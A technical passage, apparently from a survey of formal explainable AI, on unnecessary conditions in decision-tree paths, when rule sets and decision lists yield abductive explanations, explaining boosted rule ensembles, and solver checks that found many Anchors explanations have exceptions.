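On average, 32.1% of the paths in trees from Interpretable AI contained unnecessary features, compared with 46.9% for ITI. Three of the 30 trees in the full table for Interpretable AI have no redundancy, although Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write in a 2023 extended abstract of the same title that trees from well-known learning tools show it "without exception". One of the three makes only a single test, but another, for handwritten digits, has 61 paths. The figures for digits and letters are probably low because there are ten and 26 classes, respectively. A condition is unnecessary if the tree would predict the same class without it, and this happens less often when there are more classes.

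Because the figures describe the feature space, the share of actual loan applicants who would get an explanation with unnecessary conditions may not be 80%. Also, in a tree limited to six tests, removing a quarter of the features removes at most one or two conditions.

Paths in deeper trees contain more conditions that an explanation can omit. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid disease has length 40, but its explanations need only five or six features. Part of the difference may be because ITI can test the same feature several times along a path.

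Even an optimal tree can have paths with unnecessary conditions. OSDT, a program by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, searches for trees that are provably optimal for a measure combining accuracy with a small number of leaves. Its tree for tic-tac-toe positions has eight paths, and six of them contain unnecessary conditions. One path checks whether X occupies five particular squares, but the two right-hand corners are enough to determine the prediction if X occupies both.

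Unnecessary conditions in a path can hide a fault in the tree. Izza and colleagues examined a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, a severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. One path predicts the disease for patients who are older than five, are in zone 0, and have no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), no stiff neck and no vomiting. This path gives the impression that the tree took the symptoms into account, but the three conditions about symptoms are unnecessary. Removing them leaves the rule "if the patient is older than five and the zone is 0, predict the disease", which applies whether or not the patient has these symptoms. Izza and colleagues take this as a sign that something is wrong with the tree.

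### Finding the unnecessary conditions

Izza and colleagues give a simple method that shows why a program can explain a decision tree in polynomial time. Compare the path with every path that leads to a different class, and list the features on which the two conflict. For the path "high debt, high income, long history, so approve", there are three paths to compare:

- "Low debt, low income, short history" conflicts on all three features.
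- "High debt, low income" conflicts on income.
- "High debt, high income, short history" conflicts on history.

An explanation is a minimal hitting set of these lists. Income and history together cover all three lists, so debt isn't needed. The program can find such a set with the deletion algorithm, checking the lists instead of calling a solver.

A tree has only as many paths as leaves, so the lists are quick to compute. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already described a test for whether a path contains an unnecessary literal. The test's running time grows with the square of the tree's size. In the 2022 experiments, removing the redundancy from a tree made by Interpretable AI took 0.06 seconds on average, while training took 70 seconds.

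Izza and colleagues also translate the problem into a Horn formula, which a program can check in linear time. Input constraints of the form "if A and B, then C" fit into such a formula, so a user can add a constraint such as "if income is high, debt is low" and still get an explanation in polynomial time.

### Different trees for the same classifier

A path also depends on the order of the tests, which the classifier doesn't determine. Twelve different trees compute the lender's classifier without pointless tests, because any of the three features can come first and each of the two branches can then test either remaining feature.

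The tree that tests debt first gives a path with three conditions to the applicant with high income, high debt and a long history. A tree that tests income and then history gives the same applicant the minimal path "high income, long history, so approve". But it gives a longer path to the applicant with high income, low debt and a short history, for whom the first tree's path is minimal. Each of the 12 trees has four paths with an unnecessary condition, so changing the order of the tests only changes which applicants get those paths. The definition of an abductive explanation refers only to κ, so the abductive explanations are the same for all 12 trees.

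McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call two trees predictively equivalent if they make the same prediction for every input. To see how common this is, they collected all the trees that had at most three levels of tests and scored close to the best possible. For the Compas data, which record whether people were arrested again after leaving prison, they found 12,785 such trees on average. Removing trees in which a final test leads to the same class on both sides left 3,913, and these computed only 2,135 different functions. For a data set about shopping coupons, the numbers were 666, 136 and 55.

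The order of the tests also affects how important each feature appears. A common measure, Gini importance, scores a feature by how much the tests on it separate the classes. McTavish and colleagues apply it to a classifier that predicts "yes" when two true/false features are both true, where each is true with a probability of one half. The feature that the tree tests second gets twice the importance of the first, although the two play identical roles in the classifier.

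Missing values can also prevent a tree from following a path. If an applicant with high income and a long history leaves the debt blank, the lender's debt-first tree can't get past the first test, even though the classifier would approve the applicant whatever the debt. McTavish and colleagues deleted each feature value with a probability of 50% and counted how often the remaining values still determined a tree's prediction. Depending on the data set, they did so 2.4 to 3.9 times as often as they allowed a program to follow the path to its end.

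Their solution is to replace the tree with a formula. They join the paths that lead to "yes" with "or", shorten the result with the Quine-McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s for minimising logical formulas, and do the same for "no". For the lender, the result is:

> approve if (high income and low debt) or (high income and long history) or (low debt and long history)

No bracket contains an unnecessary literal, and all 12 trees lead to this formula. However, the shortest formula can leave out some explanations. For the lender who treats employees and self-employed applicants differently, the shortest formula is "(employed and high income) or (self-employed and high savings)". High income and high savings together are also sufficient, but the formula omits this case because the other two cover it. McTavish and colleagues use a longer form, the Blake canonical form, when they need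 every minimal sufficient condition.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that the Quine-McCluskey method can take exponential time and memory, and they prove that this happens for some trees. They also warn that if the program's steps don't always run in the same way, it can give equivalent trees different formulas and wrongly report that the trees differ. They show that polynomial-time algorithms can decide equivalence, remove redundancy and handle missing values. Deciding equivalence, for example, doesn't require a formula, because two trees differ exactly when a path in one and a path in the other have compatible conditions but different classes, and a program can check every pair of paths.

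The exponential worst case matters little for the trees that McTavish and colleagues counted, because a tree with three levels contains at most seven tests. It matters more for large trees, where shorter explanations would also help most.

### Do readable models need explaining?

These results are part of a dispute about interpretable models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and one of McTavish's co-authors, argued in 2019 that people should make important decisions with models they can understand directly (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). One of her reasons is that an explanation of a black box is a separate model, which can disagree with the original. A small decision tree avoids this problem because the reader sees the model itself.

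Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply in *No silver bullet* that interpretable models must be explained too. They note that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition, and propose judging a model by whether it yields an irreducible set of features as the answer to "why this prediction?" A person who reads the answer off a tree will usually give the whole path, which can contain any number of unnecessary conditions, so they conclude that a program has to compute the explanation. Izza and colleagues go further in their extended abstract and say that their work disproves the "misconception" that decision trees are intrinsically interpretable.

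This conclusion depends on defining interpretability as having succinct explanations, a qualification given in the full paper. Under that definition, the evidence against trees is strong, and some of it comes from trees built by a program that Rudin helped to develop. But Izza and colleagues rely on research about the limits of human cognition to link short explanations to understanding. They did not test whether people understand a tree's decisions better without the extra conditions.

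An unnecessary condition makes a rule cover fewer inputs but never makes the rule wrong, so the results also don't show that paths are unfaithful, which was Rudin's complaint about explanations of black boxes. "High debt, high income, long history, so approve" is true of every applicant it covers, whereas the extracted rule "if income is high, approve" is wrong about one in four of those it covers.

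They also give no reason to prefer a black box. Removing the extra conditions from a path takes little computation, while finding an abductive explanation for a random forest is co-NP-hard. *No silver bullet* accepts this point and gives efficient explanation as an important reason to keep using models called interpretable. Rudin's side has also accepted part of the criticism. McTavish and colleagues cite Izza and colleagues' finding and present their own formula as a representation that avoids the problem.

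The redundancy results do refute the assumption that the path is the reason for the decision. The meningitis tree is small enough to print on a page, but its path makes the symptoms seem relevant when they were not. A reader can check what a tree does by reading all of it, but needs the shorter rule to see why it made a particular decision.

### Learning models with short explanations

A third option is to learn models whose explanations are short from the start. Izza and colleagues recommend this as future research, in place of minimising a tree's size or depth. In *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (2022), Souza and colleagues had already proposed a measure called explanation size, based on how many attributes a tree needs on average to explain its classifications. They designed a learning algorithm that keeps both explanation size and tree depth low.

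*Interpretable DNFs* (2025) instead limits the length of explanations. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) is a formula like the lender's above, in which "or" joins groups of conditions and "and" joins the conditions within each group. The paper counts a classifier as interpretable if one DNF describes its positive decisions and another its negative decisions, with at most k conditions in any group, so every decision has an explanation with at most k conditions.

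Any tree with at most k tests per path meets this requirement, because its paths supply both formulas. The converse is false. The lender's classifier meets the requirement with k = 2, since any two favourable features guarantee approval and any two unfavourable ones guarantee denial. But every tree that computes this classifier needs three tests on some paths. Limiting trees to depth two would therefore rule it out, even though each of its decisions can be explained with two conditions.

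The classifier with ten warning signs fails the requirement for any k below 10. One sign is enough to explain why the lender flagged an application, but explaining why it did not flag an application requires stating that all ten signs are absent, whichever tree or formula represents the classifier.

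## When can an explanation be read directly from a rule set?

Every input to a decision tree follows a single path, so the path always guarantees the prediction. In a rule set, several rules can fire on the same input, and if they predict different classes, at least one of them is wrong about it. Siala and colleagues prove that the features in a rule are sufficient for the prediction if the rule never conflicts with a rule for another class. If it's also true that no other rules conflict and the rule has no unnecessary literals, those features form an abductive explanation, so somebody could explain a prediction by copying out the rule that fired.

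### Rules that never conflict

Two rules overlap if some possible input meets the conditions of both. The overlap is negative if the rules predict different classes.

Suppose a rule for class c fires on an input v and has no negative overlap with any other rule. The first result says that v's values on the rule's features are sufficient for c:

1. Take any input with the same values as v on those features. It meets all the rule's literals, so the rule fires and the default isn't used.
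2. If another rule also fires on this input, the two rules overlap. The first rule has no negative overlap, so the other rule must predict c as well.
3. All the rules that fire therefore predict c, and so does the rule set.

The lender's three approving rules all predict the same class, so each of them is sufficient for approval.

Now suppose the lender adds the rule "if history is short, deny". An applicant with high income, low debt and a short history matches both this rule and "if income is high and debt is low, approve". If ties go to approval, the rule set still makes the same predictions as the original classifier, and the approving rule is still sufficient. If ties go to denial, the new rule is sufficient and the approving rule isn't. The rules are worded the same either way, so a reader has to know how the rule set breaks ties. In CN2, for example, the outcome depends on how many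 training examples of each class the rules covered.

The conflict doesn't affect the other two approving rules. Both require a long history, so they never fire together with the new rule and remain sufficient.

These results concern the rule set's own predictions. Rules extracted from another model explain that model only where the two agree. For example, a rule set that contains only "if income is high, approve", with "deny" as the default, has no conflicts and no unnecessary literals, but the rule still has an exception because the lender's classifier denies some high-income applicants.

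### Rules without redundant literals

A literal is redundant if removing it from its rule doesn't change which inputs the rules for each class cover. The shorter rule covers everything the original covered, plus the inputs that meet all the remaining literals but not the removed one. Removing the literal therefore makes no difference in just two cases:

- *Local redundancy*: there are no such extra inputs, because the remaining literals already imply the removed one. In "age is above 30 and age is above 40", the first condition is locally redundant.
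- *Global redundancy*: there are extra inputs, but other rules for the same class already cover all of them.

The second result says that if a rule set has no negative overlap and the rule that fires has no redundant literal, the rule's features form an abductive explanation. The first result already shows that they are sufficient, so only minimality remains to be proven:

1. Suppose the rule predicts c, and that its features would still be sufficient without the one in some literal l.
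2. Then the rule set predicts c for every input that meets the other literals but not l.
3. The rule itself doesn't fire on these inputs, so other rules for c must cover them.
4. But then l is redundant, which contradicts the assumption.

It is enough to consider removing one literal at a time, because an insufficient set of features stays insufficient when more are removed.

In the lender's rule set, removing "debt is low" from "if income is high and debt is low, approve" would make the rule cover two more applicants, both with high income and high debt. Another rule already approves the one with a long history, but no rule approves the one with a short history, so the literal isn't redundant. No other literal in the set is redundant either, so each of the three rules is an abductive explanation of the approvals it covers.

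A reader still might not see every explanation in the rules. The previous section's rules for employees and self-employed applicants never conflict and contain nothing redundant, but neither states that high income and high savings together also guarantee approval.

Siala and colleagues state both results for literals that are equalities, such as "debt = low". The first also holds for thresholds, but the second doesn't. Suppose the rules are "if income is high and age is above 30, approve" and "if age is above 50, approve", with "deny" as the default. Neither literal in the first rule is redundant, since a 40-year-old's approval depends on both. But for a 60-year-old with a high income, age alone is enough to explain the approval, because the explanation can use the exact age and not just the fact that it is above 30.

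### Checking a rule set with a solver

A SAT solver can test for each of these problems. In every case, the program asks whether some input satisfies a list of requirements, which include any input constraints:

| Question | Requirements, in addition to the constraints | Answer if no input satisfies them |
|---|---|---|
| Do two rules overlap? | All literals of both rules hold | They don't overlap |
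| Is the default ever used? | Every rule has a literal that fails | It is never used |
| Is a whole rule redundant? | The rule fires, and no other rule for its class does | It is redundant |
| Is a literal locally redundant? | The literal fails, and the rule's other literals hold | It is locally redundant |
| Is a literal globally redundant? | The same, and no other rule for the class fires | It is globally redundant, unless it is locally redundant |

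To find all the conflicts, the program tests every pair of rules that predict different classes. Without input constraints, this test doesn't need a solver, because two rules overlap unless they contain contradictory conditions on the same feature. Testing for global redundancy is harder, because it may take several rules together to cover the extra inputs.

Siala and colleagues illustrate redundancy with six yes/no features, a, b, c, d, f and w. The constraints are that at least one of b and w is true, and that f is true whenever d is. There are three rules:

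- R1: if a and b, predict class 1.
- R2: if a and w, predict class 1.
- R3: if c, d and f, predict class 2.

In R3, f is locally redundant because d implies it. In R1, b is globally redundant because if a is true and b is false, the constraints require w to be true, so R2 already predicts class 1. Removing b shortens R1 to "if a, predict class 1", which covers everything that R2 covers. The program can then remove R2, which wasn't redundant before. Removing w from R2 first would make R1 redundant instead. Both orders lead to the same rules here, but Siala and colleagues warn that in general the order can affect the result.

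The example still doesn't meet the conditions for reading an explanation directly from the rules, because an input with all six features true fires all three rules. Suppose R3 also required a to be false and the default were class 2. The cleaned-up rules would then have no conflicts, and a alone would be an abductive explanation of class 1. But this explanation would be valid only for inputs that satisfy the constraints. The original rules assign class 2 to an input where a is true but b and w are both false.

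Cleaning up a rule set takes time only once, while the deletion algorithm has to call the solver again for every prediction. If a rule set will make thousands of decisions, cleaning it up in advance may be worth the time.

### When the default predicts the same class

The proof of the second result has a gap in step 3. If the rule set predicts c for an input that the rule doesn't cover, another rule for c may have fired, but the prediction may also come from the default. Consider a rule set with two yes/no features:

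- If a and b, predict 1.
- If not a, predict 0.
- Otherwise, predict 1.

If both features are true, the first rule fires. The two rules can't conflict, because one requires a and the other requires not a. But a alone determines the prediction, since the default also predicts 1 when a is true and b is false. The only abductive explanation is therefore {a}, even though the first rule includes both features.

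This is a counterexample to the second result only if the default doesn't count as a rule for its class. In that case, removing b adds an input that no rule for class 1 covers, so b isn't redundant. The result's conditions are then met, but its conclusion is false.

If the default rule does count, it covers every input because it has no conditions. Every literal in the first rule is then redundant, so the second result doesn't apply. On this reading, the second result is never wrong, but it doesn't apply to rules that predict the default class. As written, the paper's definition of the rules for a class includes the default rule, but its definition of overlap excludes it.

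Counting the default also makes it unsafe to delete redundant literals. In the example, the literal a counts as redundant too, but removing it leaves "if b, predict 1", which conflicts with "if not a, predict 0". Deleting the whole rule is safe, because the default makes the same predictions.

A different test works for rules that predict the default class. If the rule set has no conflicts, it predicts another class only when a rule for that class fires. A literal can therefore be dropped if the shorter rule still doesn't overlap with any rule for another class. In the example, "if a" doesn't overlap with "if not a", so b can be dropped but a can't.

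The same idea applies to predictions that come from the default. The lender's rule set denies four of the eight possible applicants by default, so there is no rule to copy out for them. An applicant is denied when no approving rule fires, so a set of values is sufficient for a denial if it contradicts all three approving rules. For an applicant with low income, low debt and a short history, low income contradicts two of the rules. The third requires low debt and a long history, so the short history contradicts it. Low income and a short history therefore explain the denial.

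A program can find such an explanation quickly even in a large rule set, because it can check the rules one at a time. Approvals are harder, because proving that some values guarantee approval means showing that the approving rules *together* cover every input with those values. This is why the hardness result of Ordyniak and colleagues holds even though their rule sets, which have rules for only one class plus a default, never contain conflicts. A reader can find sufficient values in the rules but can't read off whether all of them are needed.

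### Why order makes a rule list harder to explain

An ordered rule list settles conflicts by position, so the rule that fires doesn't show all the conditions that led to the prediction. The third rule in the lender's list, for example, really means:

> if the history is long, and not (low income and high debt), and not (high income and low debt), approve

Only the first exception matters, because it leads to a denial, while applicants who meet the second are approved anyway. An explanation therefore needs the long history and a value that keeps the first rule from firing. That value is the high income for an applicant with high income and high debt, and the low debt for one with low income and low debt. So the same rule gives these two applicants different explanations, and both include more than the rule's own condition.

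This suggests a general method: start with the literals of the rule that fired, then, for each earlier rule that predicts another class, add a value that contradicts it, unless the set already includes one. The resulting values are always sufficient. A reader can do this for a list of four rules, but when the fortieth rule in a list fires, there may be dozens of earlier rules to contradict.

The result may also not be minimal, and it can miss other explanations. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example with features that take the values 0, 1 and 2. The list predicts "no" if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, "yes" if x₃ is not 1, and "no" otherwise. If every feature is 1, the first rule fires, and x₁ and x₂ form an abductive explanation. But x₃ = 1 is an explanation on its own, because it blocks the only rule that predicts "yes". To find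 it, a reader has to look at a rule that didn't fire and notice that the default also predicts "no".

If the rules have no negative overlap, their order doesn't matter, because any order leads to the same predictions. The first result therefore applies to any rule in a list, provided it doesn't overlap with an earlier rule for another class. Explaining a list's predictions is co-NP-hard in the worst case, but Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report that for lists used in practice, a SAT solver finds explanations very efficiently and can usually find all the explanations of a prediction.

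Decision lists don't always lead to longer explanations than rule sets. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares the two by model size and explanation size. Rule sets did better when the models had to fit the training data perfectly, but lists did better when the models could trade some accuracy for a smaller size.

### Conflicts and redundancy in learned rules

Siala and colleagues tested how often rules from four existing programs meet their conditions. Orange learns rule sets, Boomer learns boosted rules, scikit-learn grows decision trees greedily, and Interpretable AI searches for optimal trees. Most of the data sets came from the public UCI repository and had at least 100 records. For Boomer, they used its own collection of data sets and allowed at most 100 rules per model. They repeated each run four times and limited the analysis to an hour per rule set or tree.

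The table shows how many models contained redundant literals. The percentages in brackets are the average share of literals that were redundant in those models:

| Program and task | Models analysed within the hour | Average number of rules | Models with local redundancy | Models with global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification | 175 of 196 | 35 | 123 (7%) | 175 (33%) |
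| Interpretable AI, classification | 177 of 177 | 17 | 82 (3%) | 135 (10%) |
| scikit-learn, regression | 20 of 28 | 70 | 20 (18%) | 0 |
| Interpretable AI, regression | 28 of 28 | 56 | 25 (15%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| Orange | 115 of 127 | 175 | 1 (under 1%) | 13 (under 1%) |
| Boomer | 164 of 180 | 97 | 6 (under 1%) | 20 (under 1%) |

Every scikit-learn classification tree that finished had a globally redundant literal. In a tree, this is the path redundancy described in the previous section. Two leaves of a regression tree rarely predict exactly the same number, so other paths almost never cover the extra inputs. For classification trees, global redundancy again tended to be lower with more classes.

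Global redundancy matters more for explanations than local redundancy does. In these experiments, every constraint concerned the values of a single feature, for example that a length of 17 isn't above 30. A locally redundant literal therefore always repeats information from another condition on the same feature, as in "age is above 30 and age is above 40". Removing it shortens the rule but leaves the same features in the explanation.

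Siala and colleagues suggest that optimising a tree tends to reduce redundancy. However, some of the difference in redundancy may come from size, because Interpretable AI's classification trees were about half as large as scikit-learn's and were limited to seven levels, compared with nine for scikit-learn.

By contrast, Orange and Boomer produced rules with few redundant literals, but many of the rules conflicted. On average, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped for Orange, and 99% for Boomer. Short rules are likely to overlap, because two rules that have no features in common can always fire together unless a constraint prevents it. Orange's rules had about two literals on average.

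The share of conflicting pairs doesn't show how many predictions are affected. When the lender adds "if history is short, deny" to its three approving rules, one of the three pairs with different predictions conflicts, but both rules fire for only one of the eight possible applicants. The experiments also counted overlaps on combinations of different features that may never occur, such as a husband who isn't married. Still, a single conflict prevents the first result from applying to a rule, and Orange rule sets averaged 175 rules.

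One response is to remove rules that conflict. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) does this for CFIRE, an algorithm that builds a rule set to imitate a model. The method also prunes rules that contribute little, which makes the rule sets smaller and less ambiguous while preserving their fidelity. But pruning may leave some conflicts, and an explanation can be read directly only from the rules that have none.

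### Rules that vote

Boosted rules conflict by design, because each one adds a number to a total and later rules correct the errors of earlier ones, so Boomer's figure of 99% isn't evidence that its rules are faulty. Siala and colleagues say that the overlap "is to be expected". Boomer's models had an average test accuracy of 95%, compared with 71% for Orange's, although on different data sets.

The figure may also include pairs of rules that don't disagree. Boomer's models had an average of 49 different outputs among 97 rules, far more than expected if the outputs were classes. If they are weights, two rules that add 0.2 and 0.3 to the same class are counted as predicting differently.

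*Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) describes such models as interpretable, provided their rules are few and short. Random forests and boosted trees can be written in the same form, but are usually too large to be interpretable. In these models, the default applies to every input and sets the starting total, rather than applying only when no other rule fires.

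Some rule sets fall in between. *RCProb* (2026), a method for extracting rules from tree ensembles, attaches a probability for each class to every rule. One way to use such rules is to add up each class's probabilities across all the rules that fire, and to use the default if none do. If one rule gives approval a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, the totals are 1.3 for approval and 0.7 for denial, so the applicant gets the loan. The second rule assigns denial the higher probability, but the rules don't contradict each other, because neither determines the decision alone.

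An explanation of a model that adds up votes must account for the worst case, as with the lender's single neuron earlier. That calculation was simple because each weight applied to one feature. When rules share features, some combinations of votes are impossible, and finding the worst case requires a search.

Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, developed such a search for Boomer's models. They illustrate it with six rules and a default that classify iris flowers by species. For a flower with petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, the totals are 0.07 for setosa, −0.50 for versicolor and −0.38 for virginica, so the model predicts setosa. They say one can see that the petal length alone guarantees this prediction.

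However, two of the rules add 0.385 and 0.273 to virginica's total if the petals are wider than 1.75 cm. If the length stays at 1.4 cm and the width rises to 1.8 cm, virginica's total of 0.28 exceeds setosa's 0.07. The abductive explanation therefore consists of both the length and the width. The mistake shows how hard it can be to read an explanation from even a very small rule ensemble.

Their program uses the deletion algorithm. At each step, it checks for each competing class whether that class could at least match the predicted class's total while the features still in the explanation stay fixed. One version solves an optimisation problem to find the competing class's largest possible lead. The other only checks whether that lead can be zero or more. This is faster but requires whole-number weights, so they round each weight to one or two decimal places and multiply by 10 or 100.

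On 21 tabular data sets, the average time per explanation was 0.72 seconds for boosted trees, 0.09 seconds for rule ensembles with exact weights, and 0.01 seconds for rule ensembles with weights given to one decimal place. The rule ensembles averaged about 130 rules, while the tree ensembles averaged about 400 different paths. Average test accuracy was 93.3% for the trees, 93.1% for the rules with exact weights, and 92.3% for the rules with one-decimal weights.

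They also explained 100 images of handwritten digits, using models with 10,000 to 20,000 rules or paths:

| Model | Weights | Average time per explanation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Exact | 3,773 seconds | 95.7–97.0% |
| Rule ensembles | Exact | 3,286 seconds | 95.0–95.8% |
| Boosted trees | Two decimal places | Most runs didn't finish | 95.7–97.0% |
| Rule ensembles | Two decimal places | 1,064 seconds | 95.0–95.9% |
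| Boosted trees | One decimal place | 144 seconds | 95.7–96.9% |
| Rule ensembles | One decimal place | 24 seconds | 90.3–93.5% |

With exact weights, switching from trees to rules saved little time on these images. Most of the speedup came from rounding the weights, which also helped the trees. With weights rounded to one decimal place, the fastest tree ensemble took 39 seconds on average and was 95.7% accurate, so it was nearly as fast as the rule ensembles and more accurate. The rule ensembles had a clear advantage only with two decimal places.

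Rounding changes the model, so the proof applies to the rounded version. Suppose two rules each add 0.14 to approval and a third adds 0.26 to denial. Approval wins 0.28 to 0.26, but after rounding to one decimal place it loses 0.2 to 0.3. The two models can have similar accuracy and still decide some cases differently. A lender can avoid this mismatch by using the rounded model to make its decisions too.

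## How can a rule extracted from a model be checked, and what have the checks found?

A solver can check an extracted rule the same way it tests whether feature values are sufficient for a prediction, by looking for an input that meets the rule's conditions but for which the model predicts a different class than the rule does. The rule is proven if no such input exists and refuted if one does.

### One call to a solver

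Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, write this check as a formula. If a rule fixes the features in X at the values vᵢ and predicts class c, the question for the solver is:

*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) uses a story to show what can happen without such a check. A bank rejects Clive's loan application and explains that he is aged 30 to 45 and earns 50,000 to 70,000. The same bank has just approved his friend Bessie's loan with the same explanation.

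### How Anchors finds its rules

Many of the published checks concern Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) designed to explain a single prediction of any model with a short rule, called an anchor. The method only needs to query the model.

*MAnchors* (2025) defines the goal of Anchors as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those that cover the input and, with probability at least 1 − δ, have a precision of at least τ. The default for τ is 0.95, so a rule can be wrong about one in 20 of the inputs it covers and still meet the precision target.

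The search builds the rule up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Extend it by each literal that is true of the input.
3. For each candidate, generate inputs that meet its conditions and count how often the model's prediction stays the same.
4. Keep the best few candidates and extend them again until a rule reaches the threshold with enough confidence.

Giving every candidate an equally large sample in step 3 would take too many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the step as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible, and use most of the queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, also estimated precision by sampling, but it looked for the shortest precise rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage.

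The generated inputs keep the values that the rule fixes and vary the rest. For text, Anchors alters a document but leaves the anchor's words in place, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes. In the lender example, suppose Anchors picks one of the six recorded applicants and changes the income to "high". The applicant with three unfavourable features then has high income, high debt and a short history, and κ denies them. κ approves the other five. The estimated precision of "if income is high, approve" is therefore five sixths, which is below the threshold, so Anchors adds a second condition. A sample-based explanation would have stopped at high income, because no recorded applicant contradicts that rule.

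The result depends on the distribution the inputs come from. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an anchor's precision as a probability under a stated distribution. If only three of 100 recorded applicants had both high debt and a short history, the same procedure would give the one-condition rule a precision of 97%. Anchors could then output the rule, although a solver would refute it immediately.

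### Checking anchors for boosted trees

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied the solver check to Anchors. One of their examples is a very small boosted-tree model that classifies zoo animals. The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". The toad also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad is in the original data, so this counterexample isn't an impossible combination of features.

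The model's scores show how weak the rule is. The rule's conditions on hair and teeth have no effect, because the model never tests those features. Besides milk and fins, the model tests five yes/no features: feathers, a backbone, six legs, a tail and venom. It predicts "reptile" for only three of the 32 combinations of these five, though many of the other 29, such as six legs with feathers, describe no real animal.

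In their main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five data sets, with 50 trees per class and at most three tests per path. They explained every distinct record with Anchors and passed each rule to a solver. If a rule had no exceptions, they also tested whether it contained unnecessary conditions. The last column gives the average length after they had corrected the rules, using the fewest features possible:

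| Data set | Anchors with an exception | Correct but too long | Correct and minimal | Average length of an anchor | Average length after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Compas | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

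Most of the faulty anchors were too short. On the recidivism data, no corrected explanation had fewer than four features, while the anchors averaged 3.3. Anchors did well on the lending data, where one or two features were usually enough to determine the prediction.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tested LIME, which ranks features by their influence near the input. Its explanations had exceptions less often than Anchors' on four of the data sets, but more often on the lending data (24.0%). The comparison favours LIME, because LIME has to be given the number of features to select, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of a correct explanation.

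Checking a rule took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on average on four of the data sets, less time than Anchors needed to find the rule. On the German credit data, the check took 1.33 seconds, compared with 0.39 for Anchors.

These percentages count rules with at least one exception anywhere in the feature space. A rule with one exception in a million counts the same as a rule that is wrong half the time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite 99.7% as the frequency of situations like that of Bessie and Clive, but the experiment didn't establish this. The exceptions didn't have to be real applicants, and nobody tested whether Anchors would explain the model's predictions for them with the same rule.

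### Repairing and refining a rule

Instead of starting again, a program can repair a rule that has an exception. Ignatiev and colleagues do this by changing the order in which the deletion algorithm tests the features. The algorithm first tries to remove the features outside the faulty rule, then the ones in it.

Suppose Anchors gives "high income" as the explanation for approving the applicant with three favourable features. The repair starts with all three features and first tests whether debt can be dropped. It can, because high income and a long history still guarantee approval. Both remaining features have to stay, because neither guarantees approval alone. The repaired rule is "if income is high and the history is long, approve", which adds the history condition to the original rule. If the algorithm had tested income first, it would have removed the only feature that Anchors chose.

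The repaired rule is always an abductive explanation, but it isn't always the one closest to the original. Ignatiev and colleagues accept this because finding the closest one appears to be much harder. For the pit viper, the repair keeps "no milk" and "no fins", drops the conditions on hair and teeth, and adds four others: no feathers, a backbone, no legs and a tail.

Refinement removes any unnecessary conditions from a rule that has passed the check. It runs the deletion algorithm on the rule's conditions, so a rule with five conditions needs at most five solver calls, even if the model has a hundred features.

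Repair times varied more than checking times. An average repair took less than half a second on four of the data sets, but 8.3 seconds on the German credit data, and 63 seconds there when the result had to be as short as possible.

### Measuring how often an anchor is wrong

A solver's counterexample shows that a rule has an exception, but not how many it has. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured this by counting the inputs a rule covers and how many of those the model assigns to the rule's class. Exact counting is rarely feasible, so they used a program that estimates the counts. With their settings, the program guarantees only that an estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count in at least 80% of runs, but they rely on earlier studies that found a typical error of about 4%.

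They trained binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or +1, on three data sets and had Anchors explain 300 predictions for each. Anchors reported an average precision of more than 0.99. The table shows the average gap between the reported and the measured precision, first over all the inputs that a rule covers, and then only over those that also share at least half of the other features with the original input:

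| Data set | Gap over the whole feature space | Gap near the original input |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

If nearly all the errors were overestimates, an average anchor for the census data was correct for roughly 65% of the combinations of values it covered. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates can be unrealistically high. However, their count weights every combination equally, while Anchors samples from a distribution based on the data, so both precision figures can be correct.

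### Anchors that contradict each other

When two anchors conflict, at least one of them has an exception. Ribeiro and colleagues had left open how to find conflicting anchors. Siala and colleagues addressed this by running their test for negative overlap on anchors instead of on the rules in a rule set. They repeated the original Anchors experiments, with three data sets and four types of model, and generated anchors for every validation record.

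Conflicts occurred in all 12 cases. The table shows the share of pairs with different predictions that conflict:

| Model | Recidivism | Lending | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
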